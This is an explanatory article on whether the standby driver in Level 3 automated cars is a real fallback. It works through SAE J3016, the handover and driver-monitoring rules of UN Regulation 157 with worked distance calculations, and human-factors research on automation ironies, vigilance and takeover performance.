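# The standby driver in Level 3 automated cars: takeover rules, takeover performance and whether the human is a real fallback

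## What Level 3 driving asks of the person in the driver's seat

A Level 3 car does all the driving on certain roads and in certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may meanwhile read, watch a film or use a phone, but remains on standby. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a signal called a takeover request, and the person must resume driving. Engineers call this conditional automation. Binding rules for it are fairly new. UN Regulation 157 sets the terms for type approval of such systems, and China published the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems only in 2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

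### The levels of automation

The usual reference for the levels is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers, and J3016 is a voluntary document that classifies systems but sets no requirements for them. The first edition, published in January 2014, took most of its scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a level at the top.

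The scheme sorts systems by who does which part of the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic. This task consists of steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens there, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. It does not include choosing a destination or a route.

A system's operating conditions (in the technical literature, its operational design domain) are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the maker designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a system for slow traffic on motorways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. It can be hard to tell exactly where such conditions end. In another example, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines comes to a short stretch where they have faded, and crosses it using a digital map or by following the car in front. A little later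 the lines fade again, this time for longer, and the system issues a takeover request. The person in the seat, who may be reading, plays no part in judging whether the system can handle a faded stretch.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot go on | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
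| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Level 3 is the only level at which the system watches the road but a human has to step in. At Levels 0 to 2, the person who has to step in is supposed to have been watching the road all along, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system does both jobs. Most of the argument about Level 3 comes from splitting these jobs between the system and a human.

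At Level 2 the car steers and holds its speed, but the driver supervises throughout. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the rules for approving these systems, and its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) leaves the driver responsible at all times. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both, and it must stop if the driver ignores its warnings. The regulation allows drivers to disengage from driving only at Level 3 and above, on the grounds that only those systems can handle every situation reasonably expected within their operating conditions without the driver's help.

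At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat no longer has to supervise the driving. They become what SAE International calls a "fallback-ready user" (newer UN texts say "fallback user"), who need not watch the road but must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to a takeover request. Being receptive demands less than being watchful. J3016 compares it to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without keeping watch on either. The comparison is fair for noticing the request, but responding is usually harder than leaving a building when a fire alarm sounds, because the person has to take control of a moving car while dealing with the situation that triggered the request.

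The driver's duty also goes somewhat beyond responding to takeover requests. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, SAE International expects the fallback-ready driver to feel it and intervene, whether or not the system issues a request. The driver need not notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror, because that doesn't affect how the system drives. After taking over, the driver decides whether to carry on or to pull over and stop.

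A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its operating conditions, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. A Level 4 motorway system may well sound an alert as the motorway ends, because somebody has to drive the rest of the way, but if the passenger sleeps through the alert, the car brings itself safely to a stop.

Some Level 3 cars can also stop themselves, which makes them easy to confuse with Level 4 cars. UN rules call the automatic stop a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the system performs if the driver does not respond or a serious failure occurs. According to SAE International, a Level 3 system might be able to pull over where there is a clear hard shoulder but not where there is none. It might also stop in its own lane with the hazard lights on if the driver does not respond. Neither ability makes it Level 4, because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop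 whenever one is needed, without relying on a person.

The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has plainer one-line descriptions of the levels, though it says these are not the definitions. At Level 3, the system drives within set limits, and a person has to take over "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". The Level 4 description ends "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

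A level records what the maker designed the system to do and what the maker expects of the person. Nobody measures it, and the 2021 edition concedes that no set of tests could. The edition also says that a person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready driver, even though that person should not be sleeping. The label "Level 3" therefore doesn't show whether people can do the job it gives them. Finding that out requires looking at what happens in actual handovers.

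### One handover on a motorway

A simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology supplies a typical case. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the automated car travels at 100 km/h, the daytime limit on Dutch motorways, towards a collision in the road ahead. The system issues its takeover request when the car is seven seconds away, which at that speed is a little under 200 metres. Until then the participants are busy with a memory exercise: they follow a blue box as it changes position and press a button whenever it returns to where it was a set number of steps earlier. This is their non-driving task, the general name for whatever a driver does while the system drives. The request comes at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation starts, so that nobody can predict it. (Half a minute of automation is not much.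 A driver an hour into a film may be a different case.)

Now put an ordinary driver with a phone in the same spot.

The system reaches a limit, in this case a crash. The car can't give long notice of a crash, roadworks, a failed sensor or a cloudburst. It can request a takeover in good time when the limit is easy to foresee, and *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* gives the motorway exit as the standard example.

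SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving "for at least several seconds" after it issues a takeover request, but does not specify an exact time. The system may slow the car during this period.

The driver has to notice the signal and understand it, then put down the phone, look up, take the wheel and put a foot on the pedal. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* divides this preparation into perceiving the warning, processing it, becoming aware of the situation, deciding what to do, and getting hands and feet back into position. In practice these steps overlap, and drivers can have their hands back on the wheel before they have understood anything about the road.

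Understanding the road is the harder part, because a driver who has been out of the loop has stopped following the driving situation and must rebuild a picture of it before acting well. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* uses the engineer Mica Endsley's account of what such a picture contains. A person perceives the things around them, comprehends what those things mean, and projects what they will do next. On the motorway, this means seeing brake lights and a stationary car, realising that the lane is blocked, and judging whether the van coming up in the next lane will leave a gap. The driver with the phone starts with very little of the information that someone driving all along would have, and must gather it while the car travels at 28 metres a second.

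The driver then brakes, steers round the crash, or does both. It may take time to gain full control. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes three stages in an avoidance manoeuvre after a takeover. At first the driver is not yet controlling the car, then the steering overshoots, and finally it becomes stable. The illustration is based on three people, a novice, an average driver and a skilled one, so it is better for describing what can happen than for estimating how often it does.

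If the driver does nothing, the car carries out the minimum risk manoeuvre. To make that less likely, a car under UN rules monitors driver availability, meaning whether the driver is present and able to respond, using signs such as blinking and movement.

### Takeover time, time budget and takeover quality

Researchers measure three different things about such a handover, and it is easy to run them together.

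Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate driving input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers use the term inconsistently. The international standard, ISO 21959, ends the interval at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean the point when the driver is physically ready, for instance when the hands return to the wheel, while others take it to mean the first conscious attempt to control the car. Liang and colleagues use the later point, partly because the time people need to get their hands back on the wheel seems to change little from one situation to another and may be close to a reflex.

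If the driver on the motorway grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds and brakes after 3 seconds, either figure could be the takeover time, depending on the definition. Differing definitions are probably one of several reasons why average takeover times in the literature range from under a second to nearly twenty seconds.

Even the later point needs a convention, and the usual one counts an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* credits these thresholds to extensive experiments by Zeeb, whereas Liang and colleagues cite other researchers for them. Because the thresholds measure only how far the wheel or pedal moves, a startled jerk of the wheel can also count as deliberate.

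The time budget, which some papers call the lead time, is the time between the takeover request and the moment the system can no longer cope. It depends on the car and the road, not the driver. For an obstacle ahead, it is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed. A distance of 194 metres gives nearly 12 seconds at 60 km/h, seven seconds at 100 km/h and about 5.4 seconds at 130 km/h. A system with a limited detection range can therefore give less warning at higher speeds.

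The two quantities fit together in a sum that Liang and colleagues use for designing takeover requests:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the extra time a designer allows beyond what the driver will need to respond. If the budget is seven seconds and the driver brakes after three, four seconds remain, or about 110 metres if the car has not slowed. The driver has to avoid the crashed car within those four seconds. A takeover time shorter than the time budget therefore does not by itself mean that the handover succeeded, because a driver who first brakes after six and a half seconds has responded within the budget but too late to avoid the collision.

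Takeover quality is how safely and steadily the person drives after resuming control. Response time is a poor guide to it, because a driver who brakes hard one second after the request may be hit from behind. Quality is also much harder to measure. Liang and colleagues collected 38 different indicators of how takeovers turn out, from sideways acceleration to the driver's own sense of comfort, and found no accepted criterion among them. One team they cite treated a long minimum time to collision, meaning that the car never came close to hitting anything, as a sign of good driving. Another objected that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly. Similar takeovers can therefore be rated as good in one study and poor in another.

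### The question

Conditional automation lets drivers stop following the road but relies on them to take over when the system cannot cope. The central question is whether the driver is a real fallback, meaning that carmakers and regulators can count on them to have the car under good control before the time budget for taking over runs out.

Some argue that a driver is a sound fallback as long as the car monitors the driver and gives enough warning. Others hold that no person can serve as a standby in this way, and some conclude that the car must be able to reach safety by itself, whatever the driver does.

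## The view that a monitored driver with enough warning is a sound fallback

People who regard the standby driver as a sound fallback argue that a well-designed Level 3 car deals with emergencies itself, so the driver need not be good at handling them. The car brakes for a stationary car or a sudden cut-in without help, and asks the driver to take over for things that can wait a little, such as the end of the motorway. While it drives, it checks that somebody able to respond is in the seat, and if that person does not respond, it stops. They conclude that the driver's job is fairly modest and that most people should manage it if they get enough warning.

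UN Regulation 157 is the fullest legal statement of this view. Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h* describes it as the first binding international regulation on Level 3 automation. It governs what the UN calls automated lane keeping systems, a misleading name because it suggests driver aids that steer a drifting car back into its lane. The introduction to United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) puts the activated system in "primary control of the vehicle", and paragraph 5.1.1 requires it to manage all situations, including failures, without unreasonable risk.

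Annex 4 defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a car driven manually by a competent and careful driver. An approved system may therefore carry some handover risk, as long as the car and its standby driver together are no more dangerous than that driver would be if they drove the whole way.

### From 60 km/h to 130 km/h

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UNECE body that adopts these rules, approved the first version of UN R157 in June 2020. That version came into force on 22 January 2021. It covered highways at speeds of up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia, but not the United States or China.

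On a motorway, a system limited to 60 km/h can be used mostly in traffic jams. The regulation also confines the system to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This is about the easiest setting for a standby driver, because speeds are low, nothing should be crossing the road, and a car that stops in its lane is behaving much like the cars around it.

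In September 2020, four months before the rules took effect, Germany's delegation proposed raising the system's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h and, in a companion document, allowing it to change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) reports that eleven delegations, including those of China, France and the United Kingdom, were "rather supportive". No carmaker could yet hold an approval under the 60 km/h rules, so the proposal cannot have been based on experience with them.

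The World Forum adopted both changes in June 2022 as the "01 series of amendments", which took effect on 4 January 2023. Under paragraph 5.2.3.1, a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which gives it a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. Paragraph 7.1.1 also requires a longer forward sensor range at higher speeds, with a minimum of 46 metres for a 60 km/h system and 150 metres for a 130 km/h one.

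Later amendments have been small. GlobalAutoRegs lists four supplements between 2023 and 2025, covering an entry in the data recorder, references to other UN regulations, electromagnetic interference, and the roads on which a system may change lanes. The parties present voted unanimously for the last three, which suggests settled support among governments but is not evidence of how well drivers perform.

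UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems at its June 2026 session. The Forum also amended around ninety existing regulations so that they can apply to such vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

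The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) includes a fifth supplement to Regulation 157 in its official list of texts for that session. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the supplement adds a paragraph 1.2, which says that Regulation 157 does not apply to a lane keeping system already approved under the new automated driving regulation. Carmakers would then have two routes to approval. The supplement does not change the handover rules for cars approved under Regulation 157.

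Neither text is in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the new regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the same six-month period for amendments to existing regulations.

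In September 2026 the responsible working party approved another supplement for a vote in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs summarises it as mainly a procedure for national authorities to consult each other before one of them approves a system. A British proposal of May 2026 may matter more for judging standby drivers, because governments could begin to compare what happens on real roads. As GlobalAutoRegs describes it, carmakers would report critical incidents to the approval authority, which would have 14 days to upload the information to a shared database.

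None of the first five supplements touches the intervals on which the case for the standby driver depends.

### How the car calls the driver back

The United Nations text calls a takeover request a "transition demand". Paragraph 5.4.1 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver to take over, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in advance. Under paragraph 5.4.2, the demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe handover. The paragraph does not specify how long that is, and the protection it gives depends on why the system needs the driver.

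A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the exit where the journey leaves the motorway. The system must issue the takeover demand early enough that, if the driver never responds, the minimum risk manoeuvre would stop the car before it reaches the event (5.4.2.1). This is the strongest protection in the regulation because it does not depend on the driver.

An unplanned event is one that is likely to occur but that the system cannot know about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck (paragraph 2.5). The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, however early or late that is (5.4.2.2). It must also issue one immediately if it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements (5.4.2.3).

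The demand then runs through several steps:

1. **At the start**, the driver gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both (6.4.1). The display has to include a picture of hands and a steering wheel (6.4.3.1). Films, games and anything else unrelated to driving disappear from the car's own screens (6.1.4). The rule covers only on-board displays, so a film on the driver's phone plays on.
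2. **Within four seconds**, the system must escalate the warning (5.4.3.2). Unless the car is at a standstill, the warning must now include something the driver can feel (6.4.1), and a short jab of the brakes would do.
3. **Throughout this phase**, the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop just because the driver is slow to respond (5.4.3). It also operates equipment that the driver will need, such as the wipers, demister and lights (5.1.3).
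4. **After ten seconds at the earliest**, if the driver has not taken over, the minimum risk manoeuvre begins (5.4.4.1). The hazard lights come on and the car slows to a standstill, with the aim of braking at no more than 4 m/s² (5.5.2). That is firm braking, though the regulation does not class braking as an emergency manoeuvre until it exceeds 5 m/s².

The system has to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances (5.5.1). This may be the hard shoulder or the lane the car is in, and there is dispute over whether such a stop is safe enough. The driver can still take over while the car is braking. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again without restarting the car (5.5.4 and 5.5.5). Having to restart gives drivers at least a small reason not to treat the automatic stop as a convenience.

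### What the ten seconds mean

The ten seconds are the minimum wait before the automatic stop begins, not the amount of warning a driver gets before every hazard.

Take a planned event first. At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, so it travels about 361 metres during the ten-second wait. The distance it then needs for braking is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

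36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

The total is about 524 metres, so a car approaching its exit at 130 km/h must issue the demand at least that far ahead. The braking lasts about nine seconds, which leaves 19 seconds between the demand and the standstill, and the driver can take over at any point during that time. At 60 km/h the figures are about 201 metres and 14 seconds. A car travelling at 130 km/h that brakes more gently, at 2 m/s², would need to issue the demand about 690 metres before the exit.

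No such distance applies to unplanned events. Suppose a stationary car comes into view 150 metres ahead, at the edge of the minimum sensor range for a 130 km/h system. Without braking, the automated car would reach it in 4.2 seconds. By then, the warning would barely have escalated, and less than half of the ten-second wait would have passed.

The driver cannot be the main protection against that collision. Paragraph 5.2.4 of the United Nations rules requires the system itself to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane, from any permitted operating speed. The minimum sensor range assumes braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres of that range, or roughly half a second, for the system to react.

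The rule on cut-ins shows even more clearly how little the regulation depends on quick human reactions. When another car moves into the lane at a lower speed, the system must avoid hitting it as long as the time to collision exceeds

(difference in speed) ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The time to collision is how long the cars would take to meet if both kept their speed. If the other car is 40 km/h slower, the threshold is about 1.3 seconds. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds (5.2.5.2). Many people need more than 1.3 seconds to put down a phone and take hold of the steering wheel.

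A car that meets Regulation 157 would have to be able to stop for a blocked lane on its own, so the Delft simulator study, with its crash seven seconds ahead, gave people a task that the regulation assigns first to the system. Defenders of the standby driver can therefore fairly object when critics treat results from such tests as a direct measure of the danger in approved cars. But this objection holds only while the system is working and the driver leaves it in charge, and according to paragraph 5.2.5.4, the system might not avoid every collision outside the conditions that the regulation spells out.

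Severe failures are harder to reconcile with this view. They include a loss of power, a brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure and the breakdown of an essential component such as an electronic control unit (2.11.3 and 2.11.4). In these cases the system is permitted, but not required, to begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, without the ten-second wait (5.4.4.1.1). The same paragraph allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet the regulation's requirements, but still requires it to "aim at enabling a safe transition" to the driver. The car may therefore need the driver most after a failure that limits its ability to help.

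One reply is that such failures are rare, since the definition of a severe system failure covers only events of very low probability. Another is that a burst tyre or a brake failure is dangerous in any car, and the regulation's own standard of comparison is a manual car. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the driver of a manual car already has both hands on the wheel and is looking at the road when the tyre bursts.

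### Checking that somebody is there

The regulation requires the car to check continuously that the driver is there to receive a warning. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt, the system must issue a transition demand (6.1.2).

The test of driver availability is looser. At least two separate signs must each have shown, within the last 30 seconds, that the driver is available. Examples in paragraph 6.1.3.1 include blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movement, and the use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the system cannot find two such signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react, the system must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds.

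A driver reading a novel passes the test by blinking and shifting in the seat. This is intentional, since a Level 3 driver is allowed to read. The test should catch people who have fainted, fallen asleep or climbed into the back, but it is harder to tell whether the same signs show that a person is ready to drive. The manufacturer has to justify its choice of signs with documented evidence, and the technical service that examines the car for the approval authority assesses that evidence.

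The intervals can add up. Suppose that a driver falls asleep just after giving two good signs, that none of the warnings wakes them, and that the car holds its speed until it starts to brake:

| Stage | Duration | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier signs still count | 30 s | 500 m | 1,083 m |
| Warning that the driver seems unavailable | 15 s | 250 m | 542 m |
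| Transition demand | 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | about 4 s or 9 s | 35 m | 163 m |
| **Total** | **about 59 s or 64 s** | **about 950 m** | **about 2.1 km** |

At motorway speed, then, a car can travel about 2.1 km with a sleeping driver and still comply with the United Nations rules. This is safer than sleeping at the wheel of a manual car, which might leave its lane within seconds, because a working system is steering, braking and monitoring the road the whole way. The risk is that something else goes wrong during that minute. If a severe failure occurs 20 seconds after the driver falls asleep, the system may still classify that driver as available.

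The 2.1 km figure is not a strict maximum either. The regulation requires a wait of at least ten seconds before the automatic stop but sets no upper limit, and gentler braking would add distance. A manufacturer can also do much better than the table suggests, though. It may choose an interval shorter than 30 seconds, and the system may treat the driver as unavailable at any time. Dozing drivers may also wake at the first warning. The calculation shows what the rules allow, and a particular car may behave quite differently.

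### Giving back the wheel

Once the driver responds, the system has to determine when to hand over control. In a carelessly designed system, an accidental knock to the steering wheel could trigger the handover at 130 km/h. Paragraph 6.2.5 therefore limits how a driver can switch the system off, and nearly all the permitted methods require the driver to be holding the wheel.

During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive (6.2.5.2). Paragraph 6.3.1.1 defines this as looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or having the head turned mainly towards the driving task. The driver can also override the system by steering. The force and duration required must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive (6.3.1), so a tug on the wheel by a distracted driver need not have the same effect as a deliberate turn.

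If the driver brakes harder than the system, the car slows accordingly (6.3.2), and pressing either pedal beyond a threshold triggers a transition demand (6.3.4), but a pedal alone does not switch the system off. A startled driver who stamps on the brake without touching the wheel will slow the car while the system goes on steering. Many experiments would record this as the moment of takeover, but under the regulation the handover would still be incomplete.

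These rules have a gap. The driver can also switch the system off with a dedicated control such as a button. Paragraph 6.2.4 then requires the car to ensure that the driver is in control of the steering, but it does not mention where the driver is looking. A driver with one hand on the wheel and their eyes on a phone could apparently switch the system off this way, although the manufacturer has a general duty to guard against foreseeable misuse (5.1.8).

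Several provisions in the United Nations text reduce the danger of a bad takeover. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay the handover until the danger of collision has passed (6.2.5.3). It may weaken or block a driver input that would cause an imminent collision (6.3.6). After the handover, automatic emergency braking and stability control must stay on. The car may not switch automatically to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, though it may reduce its steering support gradually while the driver gets used to steering (6.2.6). The ban on lesser modes removes one possible source of confusion, because the driver cannot be left supervising a Level 2 system without having chosen to.

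These rules protect best against the driver who does nothing, because the system keeps avoiding hazards for at least ten seconds and then stops the car. They protect less well against a driver who responds too quickly. A driver might hear the demand, grab the wheel after two seconds and look up at the road. The system can then hand over without waiting out the ten seconds, because the driver is holding the wheel and facing the road. If the demand was prompted by a load that had just fallen from a truck, the driver now has to deal with a hazard that the system had been handling, and may not yet understand what it is.

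The case for the standby driver therefore also rests on takeover quality, for which the regulation sets no standard.

### The data recorder and the tests

Every approved car must carry a data recorder, which the United Nations rules call a data storage system for automated driving. It logs each time the automated driving system switches on or off, how the driver switched it off, and every transition demand with its reason, such as a planned exit, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It also logs minimum risk manoeuvres, emergency manoeuvres, severe failures and detected collisions (8.2.1). The data must be retrievable after a serious crash (8.4.3).

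An investigator could therefore use the log to establish whether the system was active at a given moment, which bears on who is responsible when a handover fails. It would be much less useful for explaining why a driver responded badly, because the required entries don't cover where the driver was looking, what they were doing or what traffic was nearby. Times only need to be accurate to within a second (8.3.1), which is rather coarse for a takeover that may last three seconds.

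Still, the recorder could help settle the wider argument. It logs when each takeover demand begins and when the driver switches the system off. Across a large fleet, the intervals between these entries would show how long ordinary owners take to respond on ordinary trips, which simulator studies can only estimate. Access to the data depends on national and regional law (8.4.1).

Before approval, the handover has to work in tests. Annex 5 covers trials on a closed track, and its paragraph 5.2 lists the handover functions that the manufacturer must demonstrate and the approval authority must verify. They include:

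- transition demands for planned events, unplanned events and failures, with the required escalation
- a transition demand when the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the belt
- the criteria for judging whether the driver is available and attentive
- the means of switching the system off, and protection against doing so by accident
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre after an unanswered demand, the hazard lights, and the block on using the system again afterwards

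The testers may create faults artificially or push the car to the edge of its operating conditions (Annex 5, 3.2.3). Other track tests check whether the system can handle hazards while it waits for the driver to take over. The car has to avoid a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian dummy at speeds up to the manufacturer's declared maximum (Annex 5, 4.2). Trials on public roads follow under Annex 6. In these trials, the testers must override the system with the steering wheel and with each pedal, but testing in tunnels and at roadworks, toll stations and the end of a motorway, where real handovers are likely, is only recommended.

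All of these tests examine the car. The pass and fail criteria in Annex 5 come solely from the technical requirements in paragraphs 5 to 7, which do not specify what proportion of drivers must take over successfully or how well they must drive afterwards. A professional tester who expects a takeover demand can confirm that the warning escalates on time, but the tester's response reveals little about how an owner would respond forty minutes into a film.

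Annex 4 requires the manufacturer to show that the system will not increase overall risk compared with manual driving. Any serious assessment of that risk has to include what drivers do after a demand to take over. But the annex mentions "testing with real end users" only as one example of suitable evidence, alongside methods such as laboratory tests of the hardware (3.4.4). A manufacturer can therefore choose how much to test its standby drivers, as long as the approval authority accepts the result.

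## The view that people cannot be held in reserve

Many human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have a more basic objection to the job itself, one that better warnings would not remove. They argue that a person with nothing to do until something goes wrong is badly placed to help when it does. The argument is much older than Level 3 cars and comes from process plants and cockpits, where engineers had handed the routine work to computers and kept a person on hand for the rest.

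### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers may automate a plant because they consider the human operator unreliable and inefficient. But they can automate only what they understand, so they automate the easy work and leave the operator with the hard work, "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

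The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people poorly prepared for both.

When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or a mistake in the last adjustment. People take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less burdened than usual.

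An operator controlling a plant also builds up an understanding of its current state, including what the readings mean and what will happen next, by making predictions and acting on them. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little of this understanding to draw on.

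A driver who looks up from a film on a motorway likewise cannot know that the van behind keeps closing up or that the lorry ahead wanders in the wind. Bainbridge's point that it takes time to build a picture of the situation applies to cars too, though her figures don't. Traffic is simpler than a chemical plant, and the driver may need seconds where the operator needed a quarter of an hour.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and it concerns trained staff. If anything, that makes the case for the standby driver harder. To counter fading skill, she proposed regular hands-on control or simulator practice, and she thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might need the greatest investment in training. An employer can arrange this training, but a car buyer can drive away without any.

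### Four separate claims

The objection combines four claims that each need their own evidence: attention drifts, people lose track of the situation, skill fades, and trust grows as failures become rare.

The claim about attention rests on laboratory studies of vigilance. Citing Mackworth's 1950 work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, connect this with research on mind wandering, which takes up between 24% and 60% of people's time depending on the study. In one experiment they review, pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator.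 When they had more automation and nothing to do, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

A person can also be attentive without understanding what is going on. Mica Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem in 1995. Gouraud and colleagues summarise their definition: someone out of the loop has lost at least one of the three parts of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection), and losing perception damages the other two. They cite the 1995 paper for the finding that such operators respond less readily. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, cite it for a loss of awareness of what the system is doing.

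One remedy researchers have explored is to leave people part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared two versions of a simulated combat flight. In one, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In the other, the pilot kept control of the release. Participants also had a separate monitoring task throughout, and they responded to it faster when they controlled the release. Level 3, by contrast, leaves the driver no part of the driving until the car issues a takeover request.

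In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students work as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the automation found aircraft on course to pass too close together and moved one out of the way. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. In both versions the automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed, but they resolved about as many of them. A delay of that length could use up the whole time budget on a motorway, but it was measured on a slow-moving radar display and can't be applied directly to a car at 130 km/h.

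The wider evidence mostly points the same way. Griffiths and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others in which more automation brought lighter workloads and better routine performance, but poorer awareness and poorer takeovers when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees, the harder they fall. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the earlier experiments as few and their results as "somewhat mixed". Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, question whether anyone can deduce from experimental data how people will perform in complex technological systems, which they think are essentially unpredictable. Their doubt is a reason not to infer a driver's takeover time from a laboratory result, whether that result is favourable or unfavourable.

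The claim that skills fade applies least well to cars. A Level 3 system works only within its operating conditions, so its owner still drives to and from the motorway and gets the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended. This practice does not include swerving round a fallen load at speed, but ordinary drivers hardly ever practise that either. Skill loss becomes a greater concern as operating conditions widen and people drive less. The concern is greatest for those who learn to drive in automated cars, because they may lack the kind of manual experience that, as Bainbridge observed, the first generation of plant monitors relied on.

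The best-known early evidence on trust comes from an experiment by Parasuraman and others, which Gouraud and colleagues describe. People without pilot training had to track a target, manage fuel and watch for system faults. When they did all three tasks by hand, they caught more than 70% of the faults. When automation took over fault detection and they did the other two tasks, they caught far fewer of the faults it missed. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. So the participants put their effort where it seemed to be needed, which is a sensible approach while the automation works, rather than simple laziness.

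Higher trust sometimes goes with better takeovers. In the air traffic study, students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their trust rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. An earlier study by the same group found that rising trust made people slower. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help when it reflects a better sense of when the automation will fail. The owner of a system that fails once in several years has little chance to develop that sense.

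### Why better automation may make people worse at taking over

Endsley argues in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that this problem grows as systems improve, contrary to what engineers would normally expect. She describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more a system does and the more reliable it becomes, the less the people overseeing it know about the situation and the less able they are to take over.

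A driver whom the car seldom interrupts has less reason to look up, and so knows less about the situation when a takeover request comes. The driver also gets less practice at taking over. The remaining requests are likely to be harder, since engineers will have automated the simpler cases. Each uneventful trip also gives the driver a little more reason to expect the next one to be uneventful. These effects may persist as technology matures. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's list after three decades, using case studies from three fields, and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

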